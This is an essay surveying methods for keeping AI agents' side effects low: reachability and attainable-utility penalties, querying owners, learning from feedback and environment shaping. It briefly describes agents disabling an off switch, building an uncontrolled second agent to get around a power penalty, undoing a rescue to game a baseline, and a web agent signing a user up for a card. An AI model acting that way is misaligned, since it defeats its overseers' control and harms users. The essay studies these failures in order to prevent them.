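John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would supply a way to find the right variables. It holds that most of the detail in a physical system has no predictable effect far away, that what does carry over fits into a compact summary, and that many kinds of learner, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives a simple example. If two equal compartments hold gas and someone is about to remove the partition, the average pressure is worth remembering, but the separate pressures are little use for predicting what happens next.

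Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise in *Natural Latents* (2025), using summaries of data that meet two conditions. The parts of the data are independent of one another given the summary, and any one part is enough to work out the summary. For two batches of 10,000 flips of the same biased coin, the bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing more about one batch from the other, and we can work out the bias almost exactly from either batch. If two learners make the same predictions, and each has a summary that meets both conditions, then each summary determines the other, up to a small error.

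In the vase grid, these conditions can distinguish v from m. Suppose we photograph the vase from two opposite sides, and only camera noise and whether the vase is whole vary in the photographs. We can determine v from either photograph, and v accounts for everything the two have in common. Neither photograph shows where the agent is, so we can't determine m from either.

But the result depends on how we divide the data. If each photograph shows the whole room, the summary has to include both the agent's arrival and the vase's condition. (g, v) meets the conditions, and so does (g, m), because it carries the same information. The theorem determines what information a summary contains, but not how that information is split into propositions, and the change count depends on the split. A designer who wants v would have to require summaries of small regions.

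The evidence that learners converge is encouraging but indirect. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated between different models' numerical representations of text without any matched examples, which suggests that the models organize meanings in similar ways. However, these models all learned from human writing, which already divides the world into objects such as vases and floors, so their agreement may reflect the shared text as much as the world. A better test would be to train a system without human words and check whether it represents the vase being intact separately from everything else in the room.

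### Prediction and value

A common objection, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that even if the hypothesis is true, it wouldn't identify the variables to protect, because that choice is a value judgment. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the question of which variables matter as "complicated, fragile, high in algorithmic complexity", and as one that the facts alone don't settle. The article proposes an agent meant to avoid the question by disturbing fewer variables of every kind. But counting the disturbed variables requires a list of variables, and according to the article, a suitable measure of distance would have to work whether the AI describes the world in atoms, quarks or quantum fields.

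A vocabulary that is good for prediction would often contain what people care about, because people act on what they care about. For example, a model that predicts what the vase's owner will do this evening needs to represent whether the vase is broken, since the owner will react if it is.

The inference fails when the harm leaves no trace. Armstrong and Levinstein propose undetectability as another measure of low impact. They suggest that an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London of whom no record survives probably had very little impact. This is plausible as a statement about later evidence, but an AI that killed that person would have done something terrible, and a penalty based on traces fifty years later might be close to zero. Arbital's article raises a similar worry about measures that count only foreseeable effects, which might permit releasing a poison as long as nobody can tell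 who will be hurt.

Even with all the right variables, a designer still has to decide which of them should stay fixed. The death rate, for example, is an excellent variable for prediction, but an AI that cures cancer and then holds the death rate at its old value has to kill people, as Arbital points out. The designer must exempt some consequences of the cure but not all of them, because a blanket exemption would also allow a cure that copies itself and consumes the biosphere.

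The article tries to draw this line without appealing to values. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice the new color, but only a few release self-copying machines, so perhaps an agent should be free to cause whatever most ways of doing its task would cause. The article then considers an AI that must shut down a nuclear plant. People want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, however much a typical shutdown would release, and this preference is a value rather than a fact about the task.

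The objection is strongest against the idea that natural variables could determine weights and exemptions. It is weaker against using them to decide what goes on the list, where they give a designer good reason to choose v over m. Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch a penalty that needs no list of protected variables. It takes a large set of utility functions, each representing something somebody might want, and measures the greatest difference that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any of them. If one of those functions counts human lives, the penalty takes account of the forgotten Londoner's death, whether or not it leaves a trace.

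## The case for measuring lost options instead of changed propositions

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty over many utility functions measures how an AI changes the prospects for things that somebody might want. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist, argued that impact consists of such changes. An event matters to people when it changes how well they can achieve their goals, and no list of variables captures that. Breaking a vase has an impact because nobody can put flowers in it afterwards, while moving it an inch has almost none because people can still use it as they did before.

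Turner's essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* supports this with events that change few objects but matter greatly to the person affected, such as losing one's keys, being locked in a room, or losing much of one's memory. It grants that an event must change something physical to have an impact, but most physical changes have none. One commenter objected that no agent compares complete descriptions of the universe. A useful agent's model already ignores the air the agent displaces and gives weight to people, so the distance between two states in that model might be a good measure. This objection underrates the problem with encodings, because the robot with vocabulary B represents the vase perfectly well and still breaks it to avoid a penalty.

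In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) explains the practical hope that an agent that remains able to pursue many random goals will probably remain able to pursue the right one, even though nobody managed to write it down. He also describes the problem as a game in which a person reveals the true objective only after the agent has been acting for a while. Until then, the agent does best by staying in a good position to pursue a range of plausible objectives.

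### Three measures

All three measures below use the agent's states rather than the labels, so the task can still be a temporal formula or a reward machine, with the measure added as a penalty or bonus.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, R(x; y) is 1 when the agent can get from x to y and 0 when it cannot. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

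d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

With γ = 1, this is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

The five-column vase grid has 19 states, 9 with the vase whole and 10 with it broken. Suppose the agent can keep moving after it reaches the goal. After the detour, it can still reach all 19 states, so its loss is 0. After the direct path, it can reach only the 10 states with a broken vase, so its loss is 9/19. With a penalty of β times the loss, applied once at the end, the agent takes the detour when β exceeds about 0.263, even if the specification has no proposition about the vase.

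Relative reachability averages over all states, whereas an older penalty checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. The older penalty is therefore the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails in the box environment described earlier, because an agent that pushes the box sideways and then back ends up on the wrong side of it, so it can't return to the baseline state. The sideways push and the push into the corner both incur the maximum penalty, and the agent chooses the quicker one, which leaves the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box out of the corner.

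Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces "can the agent reach this state?" with "how much of this reward could the agent still earn?" The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which need not include the correct one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn under Rᵢ by taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

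R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose one auxiliary reward happens to be highest in a state where the vase is whole. After the vase breaks, the agent can never earn that much again, so Qᵢ falls and the agent incurs a penalty. Increases in Qᵢ also incur a penalty, because penalizing only decreases would permit the agent to disable its off switch. If the agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch raises nearly every Qᵢ.

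In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues use a bonus instead. When the current task ends, the agent earns β times its expected success at a hypothetical next task, which is to reach a state drawn uniformly at random from the |S| states. An agent that has broken the vase fails at every next task that requires it intact. If we ignore the time these tasks take, the bonus is β for the detour and 10β/19 for the direct path. The difference of 9β/19 equals the penalty under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two measures create the same incentives in all deterministic environments if the bonus is corrected for what would have happened anyway.

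### Compared with doing what?

That correction is necessary because the plain bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who will eat it. This would make future tasks that involve the dish impossible, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a reference agent that did nothing during the current task, and give credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. The reference agent can't complete tasks that involve the sushi, because the customer has eaten it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it off the belt.

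The baseline can cause other problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an agent penalized for departing from that baseline collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to shut it.

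Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and a measure that compares outcomes with that crash would not penalize spilling coffee on the seats. A frame clause needs a baseline too, so these problems are not a reason to go back to measuring changed propositions.

### What survives re-encoding

Renaming the states one to one doesn't change whether an agent can get from one state to another, or how many steps it takes. Relative reachability averages over all states, so renaming only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The permutation argument against penalties computed from labels therefore doesn't apply to relative reachability.

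Vocabularies A and B both describe four situations, in which the agent is or isn't at the goal and the vase is whole or broken. The agent can reach all four at the start, but only two after breaking the vase. The loss is therefore 1/2 in both vocabularies, even though B's change count was lower for breaking the vase on the way to the goal than for sparing it.

Random auxiliary rewards have the same advantage if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, because renaming the states then leaves the distribution of reward functions unchanged. A hand-written reward keeps its meaning only if someone translates it into the new state names.

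Some measures of options are less robust. Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens later. Turner and colleagues reject it because it depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. It can also stay the same when one option replaces another. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent that destroyed a vase and put a dish of sushi in its place might have as much empowerment as before.

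### Splitting and merging states

A one-to-one renaming keeps the number of states fixed, but a designer also chooses how finely to divide the world into states. If the only two states are "intact" and "broken", the agent can reach both from "intact" but can't leave "broken", so breaking the vase makes half the states unreachable.

Now suppose the vase can stand in any of three positions and the agent can move it between them. The model has four states, three with the vase intact and one with it broken, so breaking the vase loses three of the four. If the model instead has one intact state and three patterns of shards, and the agent can sweep the shards from one pattern into another, breaking the vase loses only one state of the four. If the shards stay where they fall, the agent also loses the other two patterns, so the loss is again three of the four. If the model does not distinguish whole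 vases from broken ones, breaking the vase loses no states.

Random auxiliary rewards behave similarly. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the best state it can reach matters. The best of k such numbers is k/(k + 1) on average. If the agent can reach two states before the break and one after it, its expected best reward falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The loss is 1/6, which is 1/4 of the original value. The last column of the table gives this proportion, which for a large auxiliary set is the scaled penalty before multiplying by λ.

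| How the model describes the vase | States | Share of states lost by breaking it | Share of attainable reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact or broken | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three intact positions, one broken state | 4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| One intact state, three broken patterns | 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| No distinction between intact and broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These differences can change what an agent does, even when the room and the damage are the same. Suppose it has to damage either the vase or a painting, and the painting has two states, fine and ruined. Ruining the painting always loses half the states. If the vase has three intact states, one for each position, and one broken state, breaking it loses 3/4 of the states, so the agent ruins the painting. If the vase has one intact state and three broken states, one for each pattern of shards, breaking it loses only 1/4, so the agent breaks the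 vase.

Purely random rewards have a further weakness in large models. With 1,000 intact states and 1,000 broken ones, breaking the vase makes half the states unreachable, but it reduces the reward a patient agent can attain by only about 0.0005 on average, because the best of 1,000 random numbers is nearly as good as the best of 2,000. A large λ or rewards that vary with things people recognize could make up for this, but somebody would have to choose that λ or those rewards.

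Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states and learning the weights from human feedback, since people value being able to reach some states much more than others. Weights solve the splitting problem. If the three intact positions share the weight that "intact" had before, the loss from breaking the vase returns to 1/2. But no weight helps once the model has merged intact with broken. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* concedes this in a note. It says that a description that treats the whole world as a single state won't work, but any description that can represent what people care about will. This requirement is much weaker than finding the one right list of propositions, and it is the same one that an unlabeled variable fails to meet, applied here to states.

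### Tests on small grids

The early experiments used worlds with a few dozen states, and Turner and colleagues tested five of them in 2019. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. The side effects were pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. For each trial, a program generated 30 auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, so none was specifically about boxes or vases. Over 6,000 episodes, the agent learned to estimate the rewards it could attain, acting at random in the first 4,000.

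An agent that used these estimates to plan nine steps ahead got the best result in all five worlds. An ordinary agent failed in the first three. Relative reachability, in its 2018 form, failed with the off switch and the conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues attribute both failures to its baseline and the fact that it ignores gains, and expect that it would pass all five tests if it handled both as their method does. The comparison is therefore little evidence about whether measuring rewards is better than measuring reachable states.

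Five random rewards were enough, even though none of them was likely to resemble "don't push the box into the corner". Turner and colleagues conclude that attainable rewards for different goals tend to rise and fall together. The tests also made it easy for small penalties to work. With a discount factor of 0.996, two extra moves reduced the reward by less than 1%, so avoiding even a slight loss of options could justify a detour.

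Krakovna and colleagues compared their future-task bonus with a bonus for being able to return to the start. Both kept the agent away from a vase on its shortest path, but only the future-task bonus kept boxes out of corners in tasks where some irreversible change was unavoidable. With the exact future-task bonus, the agent caused no side effects in the vase and box worlds, but the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent averaged 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world and 1.04 in the puzzle, where an agent without the bonus caused 3.

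### SafeLife

The largest of these tests used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and earns reward for building gray patterns in marked places or removing red cells. A hidden score measures how much the agent has disturbed green patterns, compared with how they would have developed without it. The worlds have billions of states, and some patterns change unpredictably.

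Assigning thirty random numbers to each state was infeasible here, so Turner and colleagues (2020) used a single auxiliary reward. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could attain. The agent then trained on its task, with a penalty for changing that amount. Turner and colleagues compared it with two other agents. One was trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without any penalty. The other was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value, which is a change count over a very detailed vocabulary.

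| Task | Side effects with the attainable-reward penalty, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Agent penalized for changed cells, relative to the attainable-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Less reward, far fewer side effects |
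| Build, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

In this table, penalizing changed cells left fewer side effects than the attainable-reward penalty in two of the four tasks, which is better than one would expect from the argument for measuring lost options. But in the first three tasks little changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells comes close to computing the hidden score. In the fourth task, where cells appeared at random, the agent penalized for changed cells wandered about and achieved almost nothing. The evidence that measuring options works better than counting changes when the world changes on its own therefore comes mostly from one task.

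Some caution is warranted about the other figures too. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same sets of eight worlds used for training. In a separate run that varied the settings for the first task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects, not 28%. A random projection of the image, used in place of the learned number, reduced side effects by 48% in the task with random cells and by much less in the other tasks. This is some evidence that the choice of auxiliary reward matters outside toy examples, and that a single arbitrary one won't always work well.

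λ was also hard to choose, because the agent stopped moving entirely when λ was too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting λ while the agent is running, and it replaces attainable rewards with arbitrary scoring functions. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates below a chosen level, and provides guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Something still has to determine which outcomes are undesirable, so these guarantees don't cover damage that nobody recognizes.

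### Effects far away

Lifting a finger can alter the weather and delay somebody's conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. Naiff and Goel (2023) use this example in *Low-impact agency* to show that nearly every act has enormous long-run consequences. Relative reachability over very detailed states would then be useless. Once the agent lifts a finger, it can no longer reach almost all the futures it could have reached by keeping still, so every act would incur nearly the maximum penalty.

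Supporters of attainable utility answer that their measure doesn't depend on how anyone represents the world. Whatever the world consists of, people can achieve about as much after the finger has moved as before. Critics reply that this doesn't address the worry, because any representation people would accept distinguishes between worlds in which different people exist. People disregard such effects, they argue, only because they can't foresee them. A much more capable AI might foresee them and cause them on purpose, so exempting them would leave a loophole. The critics add that the auxiliary rewards are also a representation. If these rewards are too far from what people care about, the measure will either count every realistic act as a large impact or count harmful acts as small ones.

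The critics have the stronger argument, at least on their last point, which the split vase illustrates on a small scale. Naiff and Goel propose counting only the effects that the agent can predict. This solves the finger example if the agent predicts the weather no better than people do, but not if it predicts the weather much better.

### Whose options

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent can achieve and treats this as a stand-in for what people can achieve, but an agent can keep its own abilities while reducing people's. For example, if a strong robot leaves a crate in front of the kitchen door, it loses almost nothing because it can move the crate at any time, but the owner can't get into the kitchen. Naiff and Goel also report that an agent penalized for gaining power can get around the penalty by building a second agent that it doesn't control, since the measure tracks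 only the first agent's abilities. Penalties for losing abilities don't have this loophole.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) instead measures other agents' options, as work on goal-preserving plans does in classical planning. When the learning agent finishes its task, its reward includes the value that others could expect to obtain from the state it leaves behind, averaged over a probability distribution on what they might want. The designer sets the weight of this value relative to the agent's own reward. With enough weight on the owner, the robot would leave the crate somewhere else, even though moving it takes time.

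Such a measure requires some idea of what other people want. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argued that an AI could hardly calculate impact in this sense without a detailed understanding of human values, and that a measure of impact would add little once the AI had that understanding. Another replied that there is more room for error here, because pursuing a slightly wrong objective as hard as possible might be catastrophic, whereas protecting people's ability to pursue slightly wrong goals probably wouldn't be. This reply is plausible for the vase, since many wrong guesses about the owner's plans still require the vase to be whole. It fails if the owner only likes to look at the vase and the agent's guesses are all about carrying water, because the agent could then break the vase and leave a bucket in its place.

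## The case for asking people or altering the environment

An agent that guesses its owner wants a vase for carrying water could ask, and the owner could explain that it is decorative. People can often tell that a change is bad as soon as they see it, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. By a count of changed propositions, this might be no worse than wheel tracks in a carpet, but anyone who walked in would see the difference. People can also prevent some damage without describing it to the agent, for example by putting the vase on a shelf.

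### Asking before acting

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe each state by features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. The agent may change some features, while others are locked. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It follows the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature from its starting value, even briefly. This amounts to a hard frame clause with the starting state as its baseline, and the user's answers add exemptions.

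Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the agent first works out which ones matter. It finds the best policy when all the unknown features are free to change, and notes which of them that policy changes. It then locks different combinations of those features and plans again, until the new policies change no additional features. If none of these policies opens a certain door, the agent has no reason to ask about that door.

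Suppose the agent may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. The regret of asking one question instead of another is the difference in value between the policies the two questions would lead to. For each possible question, the agent finds the answers and the alternative question that would make this regret largest. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

For example, a robot doesn't know whether its owner minds an open door, a displaced box or a dirty rug, and it is allowed to ask about two of them. The shortest route takes 4 moves but leaves the door open and pushes the box aside. Going through the door and around the box takes 5 moves, crossing the rug takes 6, and a route that changes nothing takes 12.

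| The robot asks about | Worst case | Moves after this question | Moves after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and box | Only the rug may change | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Door and rug | Only the door and box may change | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Box and rug | Only the door and box may change | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the door and the rug, even though its preferred route changes the door and the box. A greedy method that starts from that route would ask about the door and the box instead and risk a regret of 6.

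Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search. The greedy method often did equally well when questions covered few carpets, and the choice of question hardly mattered when they covered nearly all ten. The algorithm's advantage was largest with questions about four carpets when all ten were relevant. The tests measured calculated regret and did not involve people answering questions. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent knows no safe policy. The agent then asks about as few features as possible to find one or prove that none exists.

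The agent can ask only about features in its model, and the user has to understand the question. With vocabulary B, the robot on the vase grid would ask whether it may change m, "the agent is at the goal exactly when the vase is intact". If the owner says yes, the robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase. If the owner says no, the robot has no permitted route, because the detour around the vase also changes m.

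### Learning a penalty from reactions

People can also react to what the agent does, which spares the agent from having to know what to ask. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, develop a method that they first proposed in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). The agent starts out assuming that its actions do no harm, and proceeds in three steps:

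1. It collects feedback on particular actions in particular states.
2. It trains a model to predict the penalty for other actions and states from their features.
3. It plans again, minimizing the predicted penalty while giving up no more than a fixed amount of value on its task.

This permitted loss, the slack, replaces the weight λ, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as having to clean a rug. The smallest slack that avoids all known harm is the difference between the best task value and the best value with every harmful action disabled. On the five-column vase grid, this difference is 0.1247, the reward the robot loses by taking the detour. If no harmless policy exists, the user has to choose the slack.

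A person can give the agent feedback by stating exact penalties, approving or rejecting actions, correcting the agent as it moves, or demonstrating the task. The agent can also learn by exploring a simulator that penalizes harm. Approval is easier to give than an exact penalty, but a plain "no" doesn't show whether a side effect is minor or serious. Corrections require somebody to watch constantly, and demonstrations give no information about states the person never visits.

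Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these forms of feedback on 15-by-15 grids, using five versions of each of two tasks. In one task an agent pushed a box across a room with rugs, and in the other a car drove past puddles and pedestrians. Mild harm carried a penalty of 5 and severe harm a penalty of 10. With 500 queries, exact penalties and strict approval reduced harm substantially. Corrections needed fewer samples, but demonstrations did not always minimize harm, even when the agent received more of them. Where all harm could be avoided, doing so typically required a slack of at most 15% of the task's cost.

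### Harms that build up over a run

The method assigns a penalty to each action separately, but some harms depend on the whole run. A passenger may tolerate one fast drive through a puddle but object to the tenth. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023), the agent receives complete runs, each marked as causing no, mild or severe harm. From these it learns a finite state controller, a small automaton that reads a run's labels and predicts its harm category at the end. The agent then plans over pairs of a world state and a controller state, with limits on how often each kind of harm may occur and on the total loss to its task.

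In their version of the box task, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counts as mild harm, and dirtying more counts as severe. A controller with eight states, trained on 75 runs, correctly classified 91% of 305 new runs, compared with 67% for a controller with four states. In the driving task, a controller with seven states, trained on 300 runs, correctly classified 89% of 1,155 new ones.

When the agent ignored side effects, 95% of its runs in the box task and all its runs in the driving task caused severe harm. The earlier method did about as badly with a slack of 20%, even with a perfect model of the harm. With the learned controller and the same slack, 10,000 simulated runs of each task produced no harm of either kind. With a slack of 15%, the new method found no solution for the box task.

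The earlier method also failed on a simpler test in which harm depended on single actions. The agent could protect a rug by wrapping the box, for a loss of 5, which was exactly its slack. It didn't because the method divides the slack among states, so with discount factor γ and slack δ, no action may lose more than (1 − γ)δ. On the vase grid, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1247, that limit is about 0.0125. Leaving the direct path loses at least 0.1247 at once, so the robot would walk into the vase even though its total slack is enough for the detour. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by limiting the loss over the whole run. The 2022 tests used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, which makes each action's share of the slack five times as large and may partly explain their better results.

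However, the controller is again limited by a vocabulary. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the labeling function, which in the driving example covers puddles, pedestrians, high speed and arrival. The controller makes the same prediction for any two runs with the same label trace, whatever else happened in them.

### When the vase moves

Feedback on single actions doesn't need a labeling function. The learned penalty depends on the agent's state, so it can protect a vase that the specification has no proposition for, as long as that state includes the vase. A person watching the robot can also catch damage that a learned planning model doesn't represent. But the agent can generalize from this feedback only through the features it represents.

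Suppose the robot on the five-column grid represents only its own position. The owner objects when it enters the lower middle cell and breaks the vase. The robot learns to avoid that cell. Once the owner has replaced the vase, the robot takes the detour every time, so the owner's feedback appears to have worked.

The owner then moves the vase to the upper middle cell. The direct path is now harmless, and a robot that had received no feedback would take it and earn 0.6561. The trained robot still avoids the lower middle cell, so it has to go through the upper one. It breaks the vase and earns 0.5314.

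A second objection doesn't help, because the robot then has equal penalties for both cells in the middle column. It can't reach the goal without entering one of them, so it goes back to the shorter route. If its state included the vase's position, one well-chosen feature, "the vase is in the next cell", would let it apply what it learned from the first objection wherever the vase stood.

Saisubramanian and colleagues found this weakness in their own tests. When they removed the type of floor from the box-pushing agent's state, its model could distinguish situations only by whether it was pushing the box. Pushing the box was harmful only on a rug, so the feedback appeared contradictory, and the agent became worse at avoiding harm. The same happened when they removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's state.

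More recent work makes better use of people's time but keeps the assumption. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose both where to ask and what kind of feedback to request. The agent groups states with similar features and asks more often in groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. To choose a form of feedback, it weighs how much it would learn, how much effort the person would need to make, and how likely the person is to reply. One of the paper's four simulated tasks involves vases, with a mild penalty for breaking one on carpet and a severe one for breaking it on a hard floor. An agent that can't distinguish the two surfaces couldn't learn this difference from any form of feedback. The method also assumes that people's answers are immediate and accurate.

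### Changing the room instead

If the owner moves the vase to a shelf, the robot doesn't need to represent it. On the five-column grid, the robot then takes the direct path, earns the full 0.6561 and breaks nothing. If the vase stayed in place, a frame clause would make the robot take the detour.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm. An actor performs the task without knowing about side effects. A designer, usually the user, has a list of possible changes to the environment and an estimate of how severe each kind of harm is.

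1. The actor plans its task and shows the designer some sample runs.
2. The designer estimates the harm from those runs and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the change with the greatest reduction in harm minus its own cost, assuming that the actor will behave as before.
4. The actor plans again in the changed surroundings. If it can no longer do its task within the permitted slack, the designer rejects the change.
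5. The process repeats until the harm is tolerable, no remaining change is worth its cost, or the designer has tried them all.

In their box-pushing task, the penalty is 5 for knocking over a vase and 1 for moving it out of the way, so moving it gains 4. The designer can also cover a rug with a protective sheet. If the actor's state doesn't include the rug, the actor behaves as before and the rug stays clean. The missing feature that prevented learning from feedback helps here, because the actor has no reason to change its plan. A sheet also works when rugs cover the whole floor and no policy could avoid them.

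With 24 possible changes and no slack, the designer found a change that eliminated the harm after seeing at most five runs. Considering only three varied changes worked about as well and halved the number of evaluations. An agent learning from 500 pieces of feedback failed to avoid the harm, but its state representation didn't include the rug and it had no slack for a detour. The comparison therefore shows that shaping the environment can work where feedback can't, but it is little evidence of which is better when both are possible. In a later driving test with a slack of 25%, a designer who could try every change eliminated harm from potholes after seeing ten runs, while one who considered only four changes reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

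Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about shaping and analyzed 180 responses for each of two cases. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. Of those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor, which is just under half of all respondents for the sheet and 57% for the sensor. These are stated intentions, and people may do less in practice.

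### Someone has to notice

Both feedback and shaping depend on a person who notices the harm. People's reactions can reveal harm that nobody listed, but if the damage is irreversible, as with a broken vase, someone must either foresee it and stop the agent or accept the first loss. The agent can ask questions before it causes any damage, but only about features it already represents. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their methods to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and their feedback method also assumes that harm appears immediately after the action.

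Side effects are harder to notice when an agent works out of sight. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of a web agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. It suggests that agents summarize important changes afterwards and announce some side effects in advance so the user can intervene. But the agent has to recognize which changes are important enough to report.

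Automatic checks can detect some side effects. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents whose favors to one another can harm a team that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favors made cooperation safer, partly because the agents cooperated less. A check that reported errors and the recently edited files cut the rate of harmful favors from 43.9% to 25.5%, and one that identified the code responsible cut it to 20.7%. The agents also granted more favors overall, up from 77.5% to 82.5% with the first check and 87% with the second. These results are encouraging evidence for giving agents feedback about consequences, but the checks detect only damage that makes a test fail, and someone has to write the tests.

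Shaping also requires freedom to change the surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a permanent change may cause new side effects or interfere with other agents or later tasks. Their algorithm assumes a single agent that repeats the same task. The person who notices the harm may control neither the agent nor the place. A pedestrian splashed by a self-driving car, for example, knows what went wrong but can't correct the car's policy or repair the road.

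## Whether a richer vocabulary ever closes the gap

Someone who favors adding propositions could attribute every failure described so far to an incomplete vocabulary. If a long enough list of propositions would cover everything, then natural variables, penalties for lost options and questions to the owner are needed only until that list is complete. Otherwise, at least one of them is needed permanently.

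### Completing the list

In a world with finitely many states, a designer can refine the vocabulary until every state has its own label. The labels sort the states into groups. Each refinement separates every pair of states that the old labels separated, so changes that were visible stay visible, and it adds at least one group. There is at least one group at the start and never more than |S|, the number of states, so the designer needs at most |S| − 1 refinements.

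A designer who chooses propositions well can distinguish every state in S with only log₂|S| of them, rounded up. The designer numbers the states from zero in binary. The first proposition is "the first digit of the state's number is 1", the second is the same for the second digit, and so on.

The five-column vase grid has 19 states, so it needs at most 18 refinements. Four propositions can distinguish only 16 states, but five simple ones are enough. One can be v, "the vase is intact", another u, "the agent is in the upper row", and the other three can give the agent's column number in binary. A house with 300 objects, each whole or broken, has more states than the observable universe has atoms, but 300 propositions describe it completely. So the length of the vocabulary alone is no obstacle in principle, although irrelevant objects slowed the planners down badly.

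The guarantee applies only once the list of propositions is complete. If the refinements come in an unlucky order, "at the goal, vase intact" and "at the goal, vase broken" share a label until the eighteenth, so a clause that checks only the last state gives the same result for both until then. Earlier steps can also leave the owner worse off, as in the flower bed example. If the world has continuous quantities such as weight or position, no finite list is complete, because n propositions give at most 2ⁿ labels and at least one label must cover infinitely many states.

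### From naming to exempting

If the vocabulary is complete, a clause that freezes every proposition forbids any change of state, so the robot on the vase grid is not allowed to leave its first cell. The designer therefore has to decide which propositions to exempt instead of which to name.

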